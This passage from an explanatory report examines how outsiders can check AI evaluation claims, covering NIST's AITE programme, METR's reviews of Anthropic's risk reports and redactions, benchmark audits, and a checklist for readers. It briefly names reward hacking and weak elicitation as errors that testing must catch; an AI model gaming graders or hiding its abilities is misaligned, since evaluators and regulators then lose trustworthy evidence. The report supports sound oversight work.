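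When two testers report different scores for the same model, as METR and Anthropic did for Sonnet 3.6 on RE-Bench, the difference alone does not show who is right. Unless the second tester publishes the rerun's harness, budget and task-by-task results, nobody can explain the difference.

An outsider who reruns a test usually pays for it. The rerun also needs the same model, and developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

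### Tests kept from developers

If an outside body keeps the tasks private, runs the models and publishes the scores, developers can't train on the tasks or tune a harness to them.

In July 2026 NIST announced a programme for evaluating AI models, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part. Researchers can contribute an original dataset and receive NIST's comparison of how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit a model, which NIST tests on the growing collection of datasets, using the same data, metrics and scoring for every model.

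Participation in NIST's programme is voluntary. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, and covers quantum science, genomics and video tasks for public safety, so it can't yet check a claim about coding. NIST planned to begin testing a limited number of outside models in the summer of 2026 and to expand in four phases.

PYMNTS also reports NIST's caution that the first version has few datasets, so a good score does not necessarily predict performance in all real applications. NIST also cautions that publication does not mean the government endorses a product.

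A model can still learn a withheld test's source material or the familiar pattern of such tasks. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester also has to send the questions there and rely on an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions.

Secrecy also makes other errors harder to find. OpenAI's auditors could inspect 731 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks because those tasks were public. If a third of the tasks in a private benchmark were broken, only the organization holding them could find out, so it needs its own auditors.

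The launch announcement came before any results. The lower scores on Chen and colleagues' altered tasks support NIST's remedy only indirectly, because they are evidence about the problem it is meant to address.

### Outside reviewers with internal access

The most expensive practice is to let outsiders read a developer's unpublished data and question its staff. Only this practice lets them compare a public statement with the evidence behind it.

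METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows the kind of error external review can catch. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer would change the result by five percentage points.

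METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR thus assessed whether the conclusion was true separately from whether the report supported it, which a simple verdict would not have done. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

#### The August 2026 report

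Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14, 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It ran to 186 pages and included a section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

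The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

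METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's wording has the same weakness as the invented announcement. An estimate of 1.97 with any realistic margin of error cannot show that the true factor is below two, just as 124 solved tasks against 114 cannot show that A is better. "Not yet" did match Anthropic's best guess, but the public version left out the uncertainty, and only someone with the private version could see that Anthropic had written it down.

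In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, a filing for investors, that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That does not settle whether it had already met the threshold in July.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR published the review together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They worked from records and did not try the unreleased models themselves.

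Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytic choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

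Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a reader could argue that one unusually strong model had caused a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Access to later, unreleased models mattered because those models make a lasting change more plausible.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

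The reason is credible, since an account of what speeds up research at one company would be useful to its rivals. But readers still cannot check a finding that affects the company's own obligations. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated permission to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

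Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all point one way.

News coverage can drop the qualifications from even careful outside work. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out "on well-specified tasks". The evidence supports the claim only with that qualification.

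METR's terms differed between its reviews of Anthropic:

| Review in 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of model access | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report (October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
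| Research acceleration (November) | The private risk report, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) describes the first arrangement, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the second. The second review has no redactions, but that does not necessarily make it more informative, because its reviewers had seen much less that Anthropic might want to hide.

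Reviewers with internal access have clearly caught errors, but these catches are only anecdotal evidence that the practice works in general. The two best-documented cases involve the same reviewer and the same company, and nobody knows which errors the reviewers missed.

### How long errors last

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, after developers had quoted its scores for 18 months. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice about five months later, in July. In both cases, OpenAI looked for flaws only after scores had become very high.

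METR published its review 83 days after Anthropic's August report, and 113 days after the July 15 date to which its risk judgment applies. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60% in 83 days. By then, METR had published evaluations of two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The delay was similar in spring, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the February report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview.

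Review can be faster if it is less thorough. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 appeared in the model's own system card, but it relied mainly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied. A buyer choosing between models this month needs a fast review, while a regulator deciding whether a company's risk reports are trustworthy can wait for a more thorough one.

### Who does the checking

Developers and their rivals did much of the work described here. OpenAI audited two benchmarks on which it reports its own scores. Cursor, which sells a coding model, showed that a competitor's model had copied published fixes. Researchers at Cohere criticized a leaderboard that ranks Cohere's models.

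These auditors have the money, skills and model access the work requires, and a rival has a motive to look hard. But a developer gains more from auditing a benchmark on which it trails than one on which it leads, so even a series of accurate audits can give a lopsided picture.

A finding is more convincing when it goes against the auditor's interests. OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and in Cursor's audit, Cursor's model lost more points than its competitor's. A second audit by someone with different interests also helps, as when the independent audit of SWE-bench Pro roughly supported OpenAI's figures.

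METR faces different pressures. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies provide tokens and the model access it depends on. Its website lists 15 evaluations of models from 2023 to 2026, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three cover only models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. For most closed models, a developer that disliked METR's findings could make the next evaluation much harder.

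METR discloses these pressures and other limits in its assessment of Anthropic, so readers can allow for them, but disclosure does not remove them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR says its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

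### Matching errors to practices

In the matrix below, "yes" means the practice can reveal or prevent the error, and "partly" means it does so only for some forms of the error or with luck. Checklists have no column because, for every error, they flag missing information but don't confirm that the error occurred.

| Error | Recalculation | Preset plan | Task audit | Transcript review | Rerun | Withheld tests | Internal access |
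|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences too small to measure | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes |
| Variation between runs | partly | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contamination | partly | no | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Broken tasks, faulty graders | partly | no | yes | partly | no | no | partly |
| Reward hacking | no | no | partly | yes | partly | no | partly |
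| Weak elicitation | partly | partly | no | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Selective reporting | partly | yes | no | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Conclusions wider than the test | yes | partly | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| *Evidence that the practice works* | Several cases | No clear catch | Two large audits | Many cases, few error rates | One systematic retest, single cases | Indirect | Two reviews of one company |

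No single review practice fully catches contamination, because each addresses only some of the ways a model can obtain the answers. A reviewer who suspects contamination has to combine several checks, such as comparing results on older and newer tasks, reading transcripts and rerunning the test without web access.

Weak elicitation is a particular problem for safety claims that a new model lacks a dangerous ability. Only a rerun with a better set-up can show that the model can do more than its developer reported, and before release nobody can run the model without the developer's permission. Outside testers therefore need enough early access to try several harnesses and large budgets.

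### Checking a claim from the published report alone

Most readers have only the announcement, the system card and a search engine. They can work through these steps in order and stop at the first one that the claim fails:

1. Decide whether the claim is a "can", a "cannot", a comparison or a rate. Write down the narrowest sentence that the scores could support.
2. Find the number of tasks and calculate the interval. For two models on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is often about as large as that of one score.
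3. Count the results that the developer could have chosen from: runs, benchmarks, subsets, variants of the model and rivals. If the report doesn't say, assume that there were several.
4. Compare the harness, budget and number of attempts for each model. Check whether the developer ran its rivals or copied their scores.
5. Look up the benchmark. Search for audits, check whether its tasks are older than the models' training data, and compare the score with the highest that an honest model could reach.
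6. Look for an account of reward hacking and refusals, including how the evaluator scored them.
7. For a "cannot" claim, check whether performance was still rising at the largest budget, and what score would have changed the conclusion.
8. Compare the wording of the claim with the tasks, and replace any broader term with the work that the developer tested.

The invented announcement fails at the second step. From the published scores alone, the 95% interval for A's lead is −4.6 to 14.6 points, and the rule of thumb narrows it only to about −1.7 to 11.7. To give the developer a fair chance, a reader can ask for information it already has: how many tasks only A solved, how many only B solved, how many times each model ran, and which harness each used.
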